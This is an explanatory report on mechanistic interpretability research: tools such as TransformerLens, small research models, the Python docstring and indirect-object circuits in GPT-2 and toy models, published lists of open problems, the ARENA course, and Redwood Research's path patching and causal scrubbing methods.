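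This convenience has drawbacks. In TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, Nanda concedes that code written to cover so many models is hard to read. If an error interrupts a run, a hook can also stay attached and distort later results until the user removes it. When loading a model, the original library rewrote its weights into an equivalent but simpler form, which revealed that GPT-2 Small has a fixed bias towards some tokens regardless of the prompt. This bias raises the logit for "John" by 1.3 relative to "Mary", which makes "John" 3.7 times as likely, all else being equal. A beginner who compared the two names in a single prompt might mistakenly attribute the difference to a circuit.

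### The models

OpenAI trained GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text and people used it to generate prose, so a circuit found in it was a circuit in a real language model, despite its size. Redwood Research chose it for its study of how a model works out who receives something in a sentence. The larger versions, up to 1.5 billion parameters, also fit on a T4, and a hackathon team found a neuron that predicts the word "an" in one of them. But OpenAI did not release the training text or any checkpoints (copies saved during training), so nobody could use the original models to study how a circuit had formed. Researchers at Stanford partly filled this gap by training replicas of the two smallest versions from five random starts. They saved about 600 checkpoints of each replica, which TransformerLens can load.

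Nanda's own twelve toy language models are much simpler, with one to four layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. At each depth, one model has only attention heads, another also has ordinary MLP neurons, and a third has neurons that use SoLU, a function Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Nanda trained each model on 22 billion tokens, a fifth of them Python code. Models of the same depth started from the same random weights and read the data in the same order, which makes it easier to see what difference the neurons make. The attention-only models are especially convenient for finding circuits, since a head in the last layer can only change the output.

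The main resource for questions about size and training was a suite of models from EleutherAI, described in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The suite has eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, all sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. The release included 154 checkpoints of every model and a tool that reconstructs the exact text used up to any point in training. Researchers could therefore study when a circuit appears during training and whether it appears at other sizes. They could also change the text and retrain. Biderman and colleagues did this for the last 7 and 21 per cent of training, replacing most masculine pronouns with feminine ones, and measured less gender bias on one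 benchmark.

*TinyStories* (2023) made smaller models useful by simplifying the text they learned from. It is a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words a three- or four-year-old would usually understand. Models trained on it could write fluent, consistent stories several paragraphs long with fewer than 10 million parameters, or with only one layer. General models of around 125 million parameters, such as GPT-2 Small, rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. The stories gave researchers tiny models with an interesting ability to study, but models trained only on such simple English are of little use for studying factual recall or code.

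### Looking up neurons without writing code

Nanda also built Neuroscope, a website that shows the texts that most strongly activate each neuron in several models, including the toy ones. Neuron 456 in a one-layer model, for example, responds to "the" after "love", in what look like comments on arts and crafts blogs. Browsing the site is a quick way to find something to investigate, but the top examples can mislead, because a neuron may respond to different things when it activates more weakly or in other kinds of text. Researchers had already found a neuron in BERT, an older Google model, that seemed to track song lyrics in one dataset and historical events in another.

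Johnny Lin launched Neuronpedia in 2023 as a site where people explained neurons in GPT-2. It later moved to features found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into a much larger number of components, few of which are active at once, in the hope of undoing superposition. Visitors can type in their own text and see which features activate.

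### A circuit for Python docstrings

Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak studied one of Nanda's toy models during the winter 2022 round of SERI MATS, with Nanda as their supervisor. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, they describe searching samples of code for places where the four-layer attention-only model did much better than the three-layer one. The clearest case was the docstring, a description that programmers write inside a Python function. In one common style, it lists the function's arguments in order:

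```
def example(load, size, files, last):
    """
    :param load: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
```

The next word should be "files", and the model got examples of this kind right about 75 per cent of the time. It could do this by finding the name that follows "size" in the definition, or by counting lines and taking the third name. Heimersheim and Janiak thought it did both to some degree. To isolate the first method, they added extra names to the definition so that counting lines would give the wrong answer. The model's success rate fell to 56 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for chance.

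They then corrupted the prompt in three ways, using random words to replace "files" in the definition, the other relevant names in the definition, or the names in the docstring. They copied activations from these prompts into clean runs, one position or head at a time, and measured how far the logit of the right name fell relative to that of the best wrong one. Each corruption removed a different piece of information, so the drops showed where the model kept that piece and which heads moved it.

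Writing "head 1.4" for head 4 in layer 1, and counting layers from zero, they found the following route:

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies information about "size" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it on to "files". The position of "files" now holds a record that "size" came before it.
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 copies "size" from the previous line to the final "param". Here it works as an induction head, with help from head 0.2.
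3. From the final "param", heads 3.0 and 3.6 look for the position in the definition with a matching record. They attend to all the argument names, but about twice as strongly to "files", and copy what they find to the output.

One head thus does two different jobs in the same prompt. Head 1.4 also has to attend more to "size" than to "load" in the docstring, though both follow a "param". Heimersheim and Janiak expected this to depend on the vectors that mark each token's position, but swapping those vectors made little difference. Swapping head 0.4's attention pattern at the two names reversed which one head 1.4 attended to more. Head 0.4 spreads its attention over all earlier tokens, so each token's share shrinks as the text gets longer, which gives later heads information about position.

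As a final check, they kept eight heads and replaced the output of every other head with its output on corrupted prompts.

| Heads left intact | Right name predicted |
|---|---|
| The eight heads of the circuit | 42% |
| The same, plus head 1.0 | 48% |
| The same, plus heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All heads | 56% |
| All heads except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eight heads' accuracy is 25 percentage points above chance, compared with 39 for the full model. The evidence for the route is good, because separate experiments agree on it and the heads' attention patterns fit. The evidence that nothing important is missing is weaker. Adding three more heads raises accuracy to the full model's level, but two heads in the full model lower its accuracy, so a circuit could match the full model's accuracy without working the same way. The check also tested only which heads to include, not the connections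 between them. Heimersheim and Janiak acknowledged this and named causal scrubbing as a stricter test to try next.

Later work that studied only head 1.4, using 5,000 prompts from the training data, found many more attention patterns that mattered to the model's performance. Naming a head after its role in one task can therefore give a poor idea of what it does in general.

### Whether small models are a fair proxy

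Nanda gave two reasons for studying toy models even though researchers mainly cared about models like GPT-3. First, some circuits, such as induction heads, recur at every size, and knowing them makes larger models easier to analyze. Second, practice on toy models teaches researchers which concepts and techniques work. Nanda called the objection that understanding toy models is not the goal "pretty valid", and considered it an open scientific question how well the work transfers to larger models.

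Some evidence supports the objection. The docstring circuit needs only three layers, and a three-layer model with MLP neurons could do the task, but the three-layer attention-only model could not. Nanda suspected that the attention-only model had too little capacity or had seen too little code. Whether a toy model contains a given circuit may depend on incidental details of its design and training. Biderman and colleagues found a sharper difference between model sizes. After about 45 per cent of training, Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose terms appeared often in the training text. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern, so researchers studying only those models would probably have missed it.

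In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tested directly whether circuits transfer. They looked for circuits for four simple tasks, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at each of the 154 checkpoints. Patching every connection separately would have been too slow, so they used a faster method that estimated the effect of corrupting each one. They then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

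Models of different sizes mostly learned a task after training on about the same amount of text, and the relevant kinds of attention head appeared at about the same time. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task because other heads took over. A beginner mapping the circuit would therefore have found different heads depending on the checkpoint.

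Tigges and colleagues also checked whether the steps in the task that Redwood had studied in GPT-2 Small stayed the same across training and in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The expected kinds of head generally accounted for more than 50 per cent of the effect at each step, and more than 70 per cent at the last step. But the smallest model did not use one type of head that the others used. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

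This supports Nanda's first reason, but the test was favourable to it. Tigges and colleagues had to choose tasks that small models can do, and they acknowledged that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions. They compared the steps in detail for only one task. All the models came from one family and were trained on the same text, which may partly explain the resemblance. The largest model whose circuits they examined was only about 18 times the size of the smallest that could do Redwood's task, and they left out the two biggest Pythia models because of cost.

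A small language model is also a better proxy than a network trained only on the task. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) trained models from scratch on just a symbolic version of Redwood's task. One layer with two attention heads was enough for perfect accuracy, whereas GPT-2 Small uses several kinds of head spread over many layers, so the tiny network would be a poor guide to how a language model does the task.

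### What newcomers use in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025, Nanda was recommending TransformerLens for models of up to about 9 billion parameters and another free library, nnsight, for larger ones. nnsight works directly on the standard Hugging Face versions of models. It also lets users run experiments remotely on some models that its developers host, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which is too large for a beginner to run at home. Nanda's first choice of models to study was Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 as alternatives.

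These choices put more strain on free hardware. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 19 GB of memory at 16 bits, more than a T4 has. Nanda still thought Colab was a fast way to start, but he advised newcomers to learn to rent a GPU because they would soon find the free service too limiting.

The original version of TransformerLens could not split a model across several graphics processors and supported about 40 models. Version 3, which Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson maintain, supports more than 9,000, according to the project. The old interface still works, but the maintainers discourage people from using it. The new one leaves a model's published weights as they are, so someone following a tutorial from 2023 will see different internal values unless they turn on a compatibility setting.

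GPT-2 Small has stayed in use longer than most of the models released after it. In 2025, Nanda advised practising the core techniques on it before moving on, and the first example in the TransformerLens 3 instructions still loads it. Hugging Face counted about 10 million downloads of the model in one month of 2026, though interpretability probably accounts for only a small part.

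## Published lists of open problems and self-study courses

Newcomers had free tools and models but still had to decide what to study. In December 2022, Nanda began a series of posts for them called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It has an introduction and nine posts on different research areas. Each of the nine explains why its area matters, describes common mistakes to avoid and lists problems. Nanda put a companion guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, at the front for readers who liked the field but found research intimidating.

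Nanda graded the problems from A to D and called the grades very rough guesses. With some preparation, a beginner might finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks. A B problem would take at least several weeks. A C problem could fill a two- or three-month internship, and Nanda advised beginners against starting with one. A D problem was a rough idea that someone would first have to turn into a project.

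Volunteers later copied the problems into a shared table on Coda, a site for collaborative documents. The table has 339 entries, some of which are small variations on the same experiment.

| Area | Entries | Graded A | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | Reverse-engineer one neuron in a one-layer model |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 | Explain how a model turns "Katy Johnson" into an email address |
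| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | 9 | Reverse-engineer five-digit addition |
| Superposition | 45 | 6 | Check whether information about position gets its own dimensions |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | Explain why a network learns each digit of a sum in a separate jump |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | 10 | Find cases where ablation misleads |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | Look for families of related neurons in late layers |
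| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | Explain why an agent pursues the wrong goal in a new setting |
| Features in language models | 63 | 25 | Look for neurons that respond to Python code |

The table has 64 A problems, 169 B, 91 C and 15 D, so Nanda considered more than two thirds of them approachable for beginners.

### Two problems from the list

One of the A problems is to find out how a small transformer sorts a list. The newcomer trains it on sequences such as "START 4 6 2 9 MID 2 4 6 9". After "MID", the network must output the sorted numbers one at a time. A single attention head could in principle do this by attending to the smallest number in the original list that is larger than the one just written. After "4", that number is 6. The newcomer can check the attention weights to see whether the head does this, then try lists with repeated numbers, where the method would fail. Nanda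 also suggested checking how the difficulty changes with the length of the list.

Benjamin Qi and Ziqian Zhong took up this problem at a four-day bootcamp in January 2023 and credited Nanda's list with the idea. Their models had one layer, one head and no MLP. To their surprise, the models sorted much better when each position could also attend to later ones, although ordinary backward-looking attention was at least as expressive in their setup. They reported a complete explanation of how the models worked. Later that year, Zhong was the lead author of *The Clock and the Pizza*.

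One B problem is to work out how language models continue familiar sequences, such as "Monday, Tuesday" or "1 2 3 4". The newcomer studies a model that somebody else trained on ordinary text, so the mechanism may be entangled with other things the model has learned. For problems of this type, Nanda advised starting by treating the model as a black box and feeding it many different prompts. Once researchers had some idea of the mechanism, they should test that idea on far more prompts and with stricter methods such as causal scrubbing. Throughout, they should look for a boring explanation, because Nanda considered convoluted accounts of simple phenomena one of the biggest beginner mistakes. For example, the model may merely have memorised that "Wednesday" often follows "Tuesday".

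A participant in a July 2023 hackathon found that several sequence tasks shared components, including attention head 9.1, which outputs the next member of a sequence. The participant called the work "rushed and crude". A forum post and a paper that continued the post's work also examine heads of this kind.

### Who was working on what

In March 2023, Jay Bailey put the whole series into the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* so that people could sort the problems by difficulty and avoid duplicating work. One column links to finished posts and papers. In another, people could say they were working on a problem, with a date to show how recent the claim was. They submitted entries as comments, which Bailey approved. A volunteer named Kunvar built the Coda version, with filters and an extra column for people seeking collaborators or mentors.

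The best-known count of progress comes from a prediction market, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). Its creator found 12 problems with existing work in July 2023 and 29 at the start of 2025. The market settled at 14 per cent, which is 29 out of 200, rounded down. Out of all 339 entries, 29 is less than 9 per cent. The true count may be 28, because the creator may have counted one problem twice. The creator took problem "6.2" from the Coda table alone, but that table drops final zeros. The entry with existing work is actually 6.20, which Bailey's sheet may already have included. The Coda document's *Card View for COP* page still showed only 13 problems with existing work in May 2026, so its users had evidently stopped updating it.

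All these counts leave out work that nobody entered. Bailey's sheet links a different project for list sorting and omits Qi and Zhong's. Problem 1.13 is to find a task that a model can do and a model with one layer fewer cannot, along with the circuit responsible. Heimersheim and Janiak's docstring circuit closely fits, but the entry is blank. The entry for problem 3.18, a toy version of the task that Redwood studied in GPT-2 Small, is also blank, although a 2026 paper on minimal circuits did almost exactly this. The counts also leave out people who learned something from a failed project, an outcome Nanda told beginners to regard as "a big win".

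In other ways the counts are too high. Although the market's title uses the word "solved", a problem counted as soon as any work on it existed, including the crude hackathon project on sequences. Some of the linked work may also have been done without the list's influence. For factual recall, Bailey's sheet links a paper by Mor Geva and others at Google, who could well have written it anyway. The figure of 29 could therefore overstate or understate the list's influence, and is better evidence that few people reported back.

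### Puzzles with a known answer

Nobody knew the answers to most of Nanda's problems, so a beginner had no simple way to find out that an explanation was wrong. In February 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT, a critic of the field, set two puzzles that avoided this difficulty. Casper trained a small image network to sort handwritten digits into two classes, and a small transformer to do the same with pairs of whole numbers. Casper then published the networks but kept the sorting rules secret, and solvers had to recover the rules by studying the networks.

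Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both puzzles at a hackathon and published their solutions that May. The rule for the images depended on whether a picture was closer to a particular "1" or to the negative of that "1". Casper could confirm this because he had written the rule. Such a check is incomplete because a solver can know the right rule but be mistaken about how the network applies it, as in the dispute over permutations.

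### ARENA

Newcomers who wanted practice before trying an open problem could take ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. Callum McDougall wrote most of its original material, which is free online and consists largely of programming exercises with solutions. Some people studied the material outside the official programme, including Balcells, who replicated the modular addition work at the Recurse Center.

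The in-person course is broader than interpretability. ARENA's report on its second round, which ran for six weeks from 22 May to 30 June 2023, describes units on neural networks, transformers and mechanistic interpretability, reinforcement learning, and training at scale, followed by a project of the student's own. Later rounds took place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for researchers, and lasted four or five weeks. The impact reports for ARENA 4.0, 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0 give these figures:

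| Round | Participants | Average enjoyment, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 33 | 9.1 |
| 5.0 | 28 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 (September to October 2025) | 27 | 8.9 |
| 7.0 (January to February 2026) | 29 | 9.7 |

Enjoying a course is weak evidence of having learned from it, and later careers are a better test. ARENA lists former participants who joined mentorship programmes such as MATS, took engineering jobs at Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, or founded their own organisations. But ARENA's first criterion for success is recruiting high-quality participants, and some of them would presumably have found such work without it. One reader of an impact report noted that four people had found jobs in AI safety within four weeks and asked what would have happened to them otherwise, which a list of alumni cannot show.

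Funders seem to have been satisfied with the programme. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended £245,895 for it in 2024 and £817,200 in 2025. Nanda's list, by comparison, was a set of blog posts that volunteers maintained in their spare time.

### The lists of 2024 and 2025

In July 2024, Nanda added a notice that the series was "fairly out of date" and that he no longer recommended it as a source of problems. The main omission was sparse autoencoders, which researchers widely adopted after he wrote the list.

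Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, published a list of projects that year because its interpretability team had more ideas than it could pursue and thought that Nanda's list no longer reflected current research. The team listed each idea with the name of the person who proposed it, so newcomers knew whom to contact, but did not grade the ideas by difficulty as Nanda had.

Many of the projects concern the new tools themselves. One is to find out whether pairs of sparse autoencoder components pointing in opposite directions occur in language models. Each component can only switch on in one direction, so an autoencoder needs two to capture a property that a model stores on a scale from negative to positive. Another project is to build public benchmarks, because researchers found it very hard to judge whether one autoencoder was better than another. Others are much more ambitious.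 Lee Sharkey proposed describing every feature, and every connection between features, in AlexNet, an eight-layer image network from 2012. Lucius Bushnaq suggested writing Python code for every mechanism that researchers could find in a tiny model trained on children's stories, then comparing the code's predictions with the model's.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the January 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues, is addressed to the field as a whole, and few of its problems would suit a beginner with two weeks to spare. Apollo Research compiled it for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, from the views of 29 authors, and it appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The survey covers problems of method, problems of application (such as monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning) and social problems (such as how technical progress could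 inform policy). Its authors include Casper and Nanda, as well as Chughtai and Heimersheim, who had both done projects at SERI MATS two years earlier.

The biggest change from 2022 is in researchers' assumptions about which parts of a network to study. Many of Nanda's problems involve working out what a given neuron or attention head does. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide into such parts, since a single neuron or head often does several unrelated things. Part of their evidence about heads comes from Janiak's later work on the docstring model, so a community project on one of Nanda's toy models helped to discredit the kind of question it started from. Sharkey and colleagues treat both finding the right parts and testing descriptions of them as unsolved problems. Nanda had already considered these doubts in 2022. Techniques were the second-largest area on the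 list, and several entries involved trying to break them.

By December 2025, Nanda had become pessimistic about ambitious reverse engineering, the aim behind much of the 2022 list, and was recommending more pragmatic projects.

### Did the lists help?

The best argument for publishing a list is that it saves beginners the search for a problem. Choosing one takes experience they lack, and in 2022 few people could advise them. Soon after the series appeared, a contributor to the forum thread *What's the simplest concrete unsolved problem in AI* recommended it, saying that no experienced researcher had set out such specific problems before, but admitted to not having read it closely. Apollo Research, which had more opportunity to see the results, called such lists "very useful for people breaking into the field". These are impressions, but Qi and Zhong's project shows that at least some people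 who started from the list had a result within weeks.

There is less evidence that the lists prevented duplication. Between 14 April and 4 May 2023, one volunteer claimed five problems on superposition. The Coda table shows finished work for only one of the five, and Bailey's sheet credits that work to someone else. A reader who trusted the claims would have avoided problems that perhaps nobody was working on. Duplication is also less wasteful when the aim is to learn, and a second look at the same permutation network exposed the disagreement over how it worked.

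Bailey's sheet gives some support to the worry that lists steer people towards easy questions. By mid-2025, at least ten of the 33 algorithmic problems had finished work attached, compared with about six of the 38 on circuits in real language models and none of the 23 on toy language models. The sheet omits some finished work, such as the docstring circuit, but newcomers still appear to have preferred tasks whose correct outputs they could check. Nanda had recommended these tasks as good practice but warned that they were less useful. Beginners might have made the same choice without a list, since modular addition was already a popular example to copy.

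Lists also keep circulating after their authors have lost confidence in them. In the first 98 entries of Bailey's sheet alone, five people claimed problems after Nanda's July 2024 notice, the last in May 2025. One of them wanted to work on five-digit addition, although the sheet already linked to an explanation from October 2023.

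## Redwood Research's circuit study and its test for explanations

Redwood Research in Berkeley developed causal scrubbing, the strict test that Nanda recommended in his list. Redwood's researchers had just mapped a circuit in GPT-2 Small and wanted a more reliable way to tell whether such maps were right.

### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

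Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They called this approach "streetlight interpretability" and conceded that a behaviour chosen because it is easy to explain is probably not typical of what language models do.

In their account, the model follows roughly this rule, using 26 of its 144 attention heads. For the sentence about Mary and John, the information moves as follows.

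1. At "went", previous-token heads record that the token before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to "went", where they find the record. Both kinds write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where.
3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this information across.
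4. Also at "to", three name mover heads attend to the earlier names. The information from the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Unlike the name movers, two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging protects the model from confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily. The remaining eight heads are backups.

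An induction head would normally raise the logit of "went", the word that followed "John" the first time, but in this circuit its output mainly serves as a pointer to the position of the first "John". To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences where the pointer would differ. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly did. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the reduction was less than 8 per cent of that from patching the S-inhibition heads. They did not work out how the heads encode the position.

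### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can show that a head matters, but not which later component uses its output, because the patched value affects everything downstream. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these effects. It passes the patched value to one chosen receiver and prevents it from reaching the other attention heads.

An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. It then copies value vectors from the positions it attends to. To test whether head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8) influences where the name movers attend, a researcher would do the following.

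1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on a sentence with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sentence contains no clue about which one to choose.
3. Run the original sentence again, but compute the name movers' queries as if head 8.6 had produced its output from the three-name sentence. Hold the other heads in between at their original outputs.
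4. Let the rest of the model run normally and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. This lowered the logit difference most for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, and raised it for 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries then identified four S-inhibition heads. Patching the paths into those heads' values identified the duplicate-token and induction heads, and patching the paths into the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads.

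A strong effect on a path doesn't show what a head does, so the researchers checked the heads' functions separately. For the name movers, they took the vector at a name, passed it through the weights that determine what the head copies, and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They had less evidence for the duplicate-token and induction heads, for which they skipped some checks for lack of time.

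The choice of replacement sentences nearly misled the researchers. In an early version of the work, they knocked out heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the task's own sentences. Removing the duplicate-token and induction heads this way seemed to make little difference, because the average still contained the information that a name was repeated, though not which one. Averaging over sentences with three different names removed that information too.

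### Backup heads and faithfulness

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which normally contributed little, had started copying the name instead. The researchers called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". Four closely resembled ordinary name movers, two copied both names about equally, and the other two favoured the subject. The researchers suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

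The backups made it harder to tell whether the circuit was complete. To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads, replaced every other head's output with its average over three-name sentences, and compared the logit difference with the full model's:

gap = |3.56 − circuit's logit difference| = 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56

The Redwood researchers reported that their circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer, within 0.1 of the model's score. Leaving out heads that work against the right answer can raise a circuit's score, as happened with the docstring circuit, so a circuit that is more faithful by this measure may be less complete.

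For this reason they added a completeness test. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then knocking out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model should do similar damage to both. The 26-head circuit passed when they chose the heads at random or removed a whole class, and the simpler circuit did much worse. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads for which the 26-head circuit and the full model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly all of the original logit difference. The search found similarly large gaps for the simpler circuit. They also tested minimality, meaning that the circuit contains nothing irrelevant, and found that every head could change the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

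One reviewer objected that the faithfulness score compares averages. A circuit that favours "Mary" too strongly in some sentences and too weakly in others can match the model on average and still be wrong about each sentence. The conference's programme chairs asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and for changes to overstated claims. The circuit also omits the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. The model could still do the task after losing any one MLP layer other than the first, but not after losing all the later ones at once.

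Under this explanation, the model picks the name that occurs only once, so mentioning Mary again should cause errors. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" added in the middle, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. One of the researchers came up with these examples in an hour, though Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found them without knowing about the circuit.

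The task has remained popular. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study GPT-2 Small, partly because researchers can compare new findings with the published circuit.

### How causal scrubbing works

Knocking out everything outside a circuit tests which components matter, but it doesn't test claims about what they compute. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues set out a procedure for testing such claims in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. If an explanation says a component responds to only one property of the input, the procedure replaces the component's output with its output on another input that has the same property. If the explanation is right, this should not worsen the model's performance.

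1. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph. Each node computes some property of the input, and the researcher matches it to a part of the model.
2. For each part, the graph determines which inputs count as equivalent, namely those that give the matching node the same value.
3. The procedure picks a reference input and works backwards from the model's output. It gives each part an activation from a randomly chosen equivalent input. Parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant get activations from any input at all.
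4. It repeats this many times and compares the model's average performance with its performance before the swaps.

If one component feeds several others, the procedure copies it so that each path from input to output can have its own input. Redwood calls this "treeifying" the model. Unlike zeros or averages, the swapped activations are values the component actually produces, although they may be combined in ways that never occur in the original model.

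Suppose a toy model classifies strings of four brackets as balanced, like (()) and ()(), or unbalanced. It has two parts, A and B, and answers "balanced" only if both output yes. A researcher proposes that A checks whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and that B checks whether every closing bracket has a matching opening bracket before it.

Suppose the reference is `(())`. Of the 16 possible strings, six have equal numbers of each bracket: `(())`, `()()`, `())(`, `)(()`, `)()(` and `))((`. According to the explanation, A treats these six alike, so the procedure might give it `))((`. Six strings also pass B's test, including `((((`, so the procedure might give B that string. Neither string is balanced, but if the explanation is right, both parts still indicate that the string is balanced, and the model still gives the right answer for `(())`.

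Now suppose that A also checks whether the first bracket is an opening one. The original model still makes no mistakes, but with ))(( as its input A votes no, and the scrubbed model wrongly rejects (()). Three of A's six possible strings begin with a closing bracket, so this happens half the time. The scrubbed model makes no errors on unbalanced references, because at least one part always gets a string that it votes against. Over all 16 strings, it therefore gets 15 right on average, which is 14 unbalanced strings and one of the two balanced ones. Shuffling the model's answers among the strings would leave 12.5 right on average, so the explanation recovers

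(15 − 12.5) / (16 − 12.5) = 2.5/3.5 ≈ 71 per cent

of the performance. If the researcher adds the check on the first bracket to the explanation, the score rises to 100 per cent.

### Redwood's results

Redwood tried the method on a bracket classifier, a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer that reads up to 40 brackets. It is 99.99 per cent accurate on random strings. The researchers had already studied it and believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets, while head 2.1 checked their order. They measured the loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and rescaled it so that shuffled answers scored 0 per cent and the intact model scored 100 per cent.

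| Explanation tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare numbers, head 2.1 checks order | 88% |
| The same, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first bracket | 93% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0 | 88% |
| Head 2.1 combines a separate check at each position | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate account of what each check measures | 84% |
| All the detailed claims together | 72% |

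The real model, like the toy one, also checked the first bracket. Redwood already suspected this, and pointed out that it could not have detected the omission from the 88 per cent score alone. The claim about head 0.0 has less support than its 88 per cent suggests, because replacing that head's output with its output on a random string still recovered 84 per cent.

In a comment under the results, one of Redwood's researchers pointed out a more awkward problem with the 72 per cent, which is that a program that ignored its input would score about 87 per cent on the same scale. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, and a program that always gave that probability would have a loss of about 0.57, compared with 1.22 for the scrubbed model. Its score would be so high because shuffling a very confident model's answers produces a loss of 4.30. The researcher conceded that the team should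 have included this comparison, but argued that the result was still meaningful, partly because the model is so confident.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a second test, on a two-layer model without MLPs. The standard explanation is that an induction head's query comes from the current token, its key from a previous-token head, and its value from the token it copies. The researchers measured the model's loss at places in ordinary text where induction was likely to help. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text. Each explanation's score is the share of this 0.053 difference that it recovered.

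| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads, for queries, as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

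Errors that each looked tolerable added up, and the textbook account explained only about a third of what these heads contributed. Several people who co-wrote Anthropic's induction heads paper had guessed roughly this figure when Redwood described the experiment to them. The 91 per cent result is less impressive than it looks because it comes from letting four heads run as they normally do. Redwood preferred the last explanation, which recovered less but was more specific about how the heads worked.

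### Scrubbing the indirect object circuit

Variengien later applied causal scrubbing to the indirect object circuit and posted the results as a forum comment. In the first set-up, the heads could receive real information only along the paths in the published diagram, but the MLPs on those paths ran freely. The model kept 50 per cent of its original logit difference. In the second, heads inside the circuit could not pass information to each other through MLPs, and the model kept 22 per cent.

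Both figures are far below the 87 per cent in the paper. Variengien gave two reasons for the gap. Swapping in activations from other sentences does more damage than replacing them with an average, and causal scrubbing restricts paths as well as components. In the original faithfulness test, a name mover could still receive information from an induction head by a route that was not in the diagram.

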